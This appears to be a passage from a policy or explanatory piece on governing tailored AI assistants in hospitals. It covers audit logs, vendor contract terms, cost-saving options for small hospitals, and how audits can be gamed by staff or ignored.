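Audit logs may worry some managers because they might give a patient's lawyers evidence against the hospital, particularly if the hospital knew that a setting was hiding warnings and left it on. But without logs, the hospital would not find the other patients at risk, and it could not show that a nurse never received the alarm. The hospital should therefore record who approved each bounded setting, on what evidence, and what the affected staff were told.

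### What to put in the contract

Much of the audit is impossible without the vendor's cooperation, and a hospital has most influence before it signs. The contract should include these terms:

1. **Logs.** The hospital can export each question, the model's original answer, the answer on the screen, the settings and the model version.
2. **An untailored mode.** The hospital can run it in the background on live cases. Since this may nearly double the number of answers the model generates, the contract should fix the price.
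3. **Switches.** The hospital can turn off memory, saved instructions or learned rankings for all users without the vendor's help.
4. **Notice of updates.** The vendor gives, say, 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its built-in instructions or its memory system, and keeps the old version available while the hospital tests the new one. For urgent security fixes, notice on the same day is enough.
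5. **Training.** The vendor says whose ratings shaped the model and what it told the raters to prefer.
6. **A trial on local cases.** The tool runs in the background before the hospital commits to buying it.
7. **Freedom to share.** The hospital can show its test results to other hospitals and to regulators.

The fourth term requires little more than FDA already recommends for devices with an authorised change plan. FDA recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users what has changed, how the change was tested and how the device now performs. A hospital can ask for the same information about an assistant that is not a device.

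Vendors may resist the sixth. Several people told Ganesh and colleagues that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods, and a UK radiologist said procurement rules made the hospital score the vendor's evidence instead of testing the tool on the hospital's own data. The seventh matters because hospitals have little independent information about how these tools perform. One US radiologist wanted a neutral collection of real performance data, like the magazine Consumer Reports, but people in both countries said fears about liability and reputation discourage sharing such data.

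### What a small hospital can drop or share

Many hospitals lack the staff for this work. A US radiologist outside an academic centre told Ganesh and colleagues that the department relied on vendors to report performance because it could not afford its own checks. Some hospitals used volunteers or temporary staff, such as medical students and residents, for governance work. Even a US academic centre was still writing its AI policy, according to a physicist there.

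These interviews covered 15 institutions, so they can't show what share of hospitals test their AI locally. All but one of the US participants worked at academic medical centres, which usually have more money and expertise, so the typical US hospital probably does less local testing. In the Texas focus groups, participants worried about hospitals that serve poorer patients, because developers mostly validate their tools at well-resourced centres.

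A small hospital can reduce the work most easily by allowing less tailoring. The full test before release compared the untailored version with four profiles and produced 8,575 answers. If the hospital switched off memory and personal instructions and gave everybody one shared template, it would test only two versions and score 3,430 answers. At two minutes each, scoring would take about 114 hours instead of 286. Users would lose some control, so they need to help write the shared template.

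Hospitals with the same tool and settings can also share the quarterly expert review. If five hospitals divide 400 cases, each reviews 80, which takes about 27 hours with two reviewers per case. However, the combined result could hide a problem at one hospital whose patients are older or sicker, so each hospital should still run a small set of its own cases.

A small hospital can leave randomised comparisons and studies of deaths to larger networks, but it should keep the automatic check for missing warnings, the weekly run of 20 test cases, and the named person who can switch a feature off. These take little time once in place, and together they cover the most dangerous failures.

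### Why an audit can fail

Staff may learn to satisfy the measure without improving care. Suppose a program checks discharge notes for dangerous potassium results by searching for the word "potassium". A department that wants to avoid a tighter limit adds the line "potassium reviewed" to its template. The measured omission rate falls from 4% to 1%, although the notes contain no more results than before.

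Expert reading can catch this. If reviewers find the result missing from eight of 200 notes, their estimate is still 4%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 8%, which excludes the program's 1%. Such a gap should itself trigger action. The hospital can also change some of its test cases each quarter and keep them from departments and vendors. Nobody's pay or promotion should depend on the numbers.

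The other risk is that the audit works but nobody acts on its findings. This is likely where a committee can only advise, or where the report's recipients would have to overrule a senior colleague. Staff may then act on their own. A UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that some practitioners had switched off a stroke detection tool because nobody had consulted them before introducing it.

An automatic default makes it harder for the hospital to ignore a finding. When a finding meets a trigger, the safety lead returns the setting to the untailored version, which stays in place until the committee votes to restore the tailoring and publishes its reasons inside the hospital. The hospital should also rehearse the procedure, for example by asking the deputy on call to remove a setting at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes to disappear from every screen.
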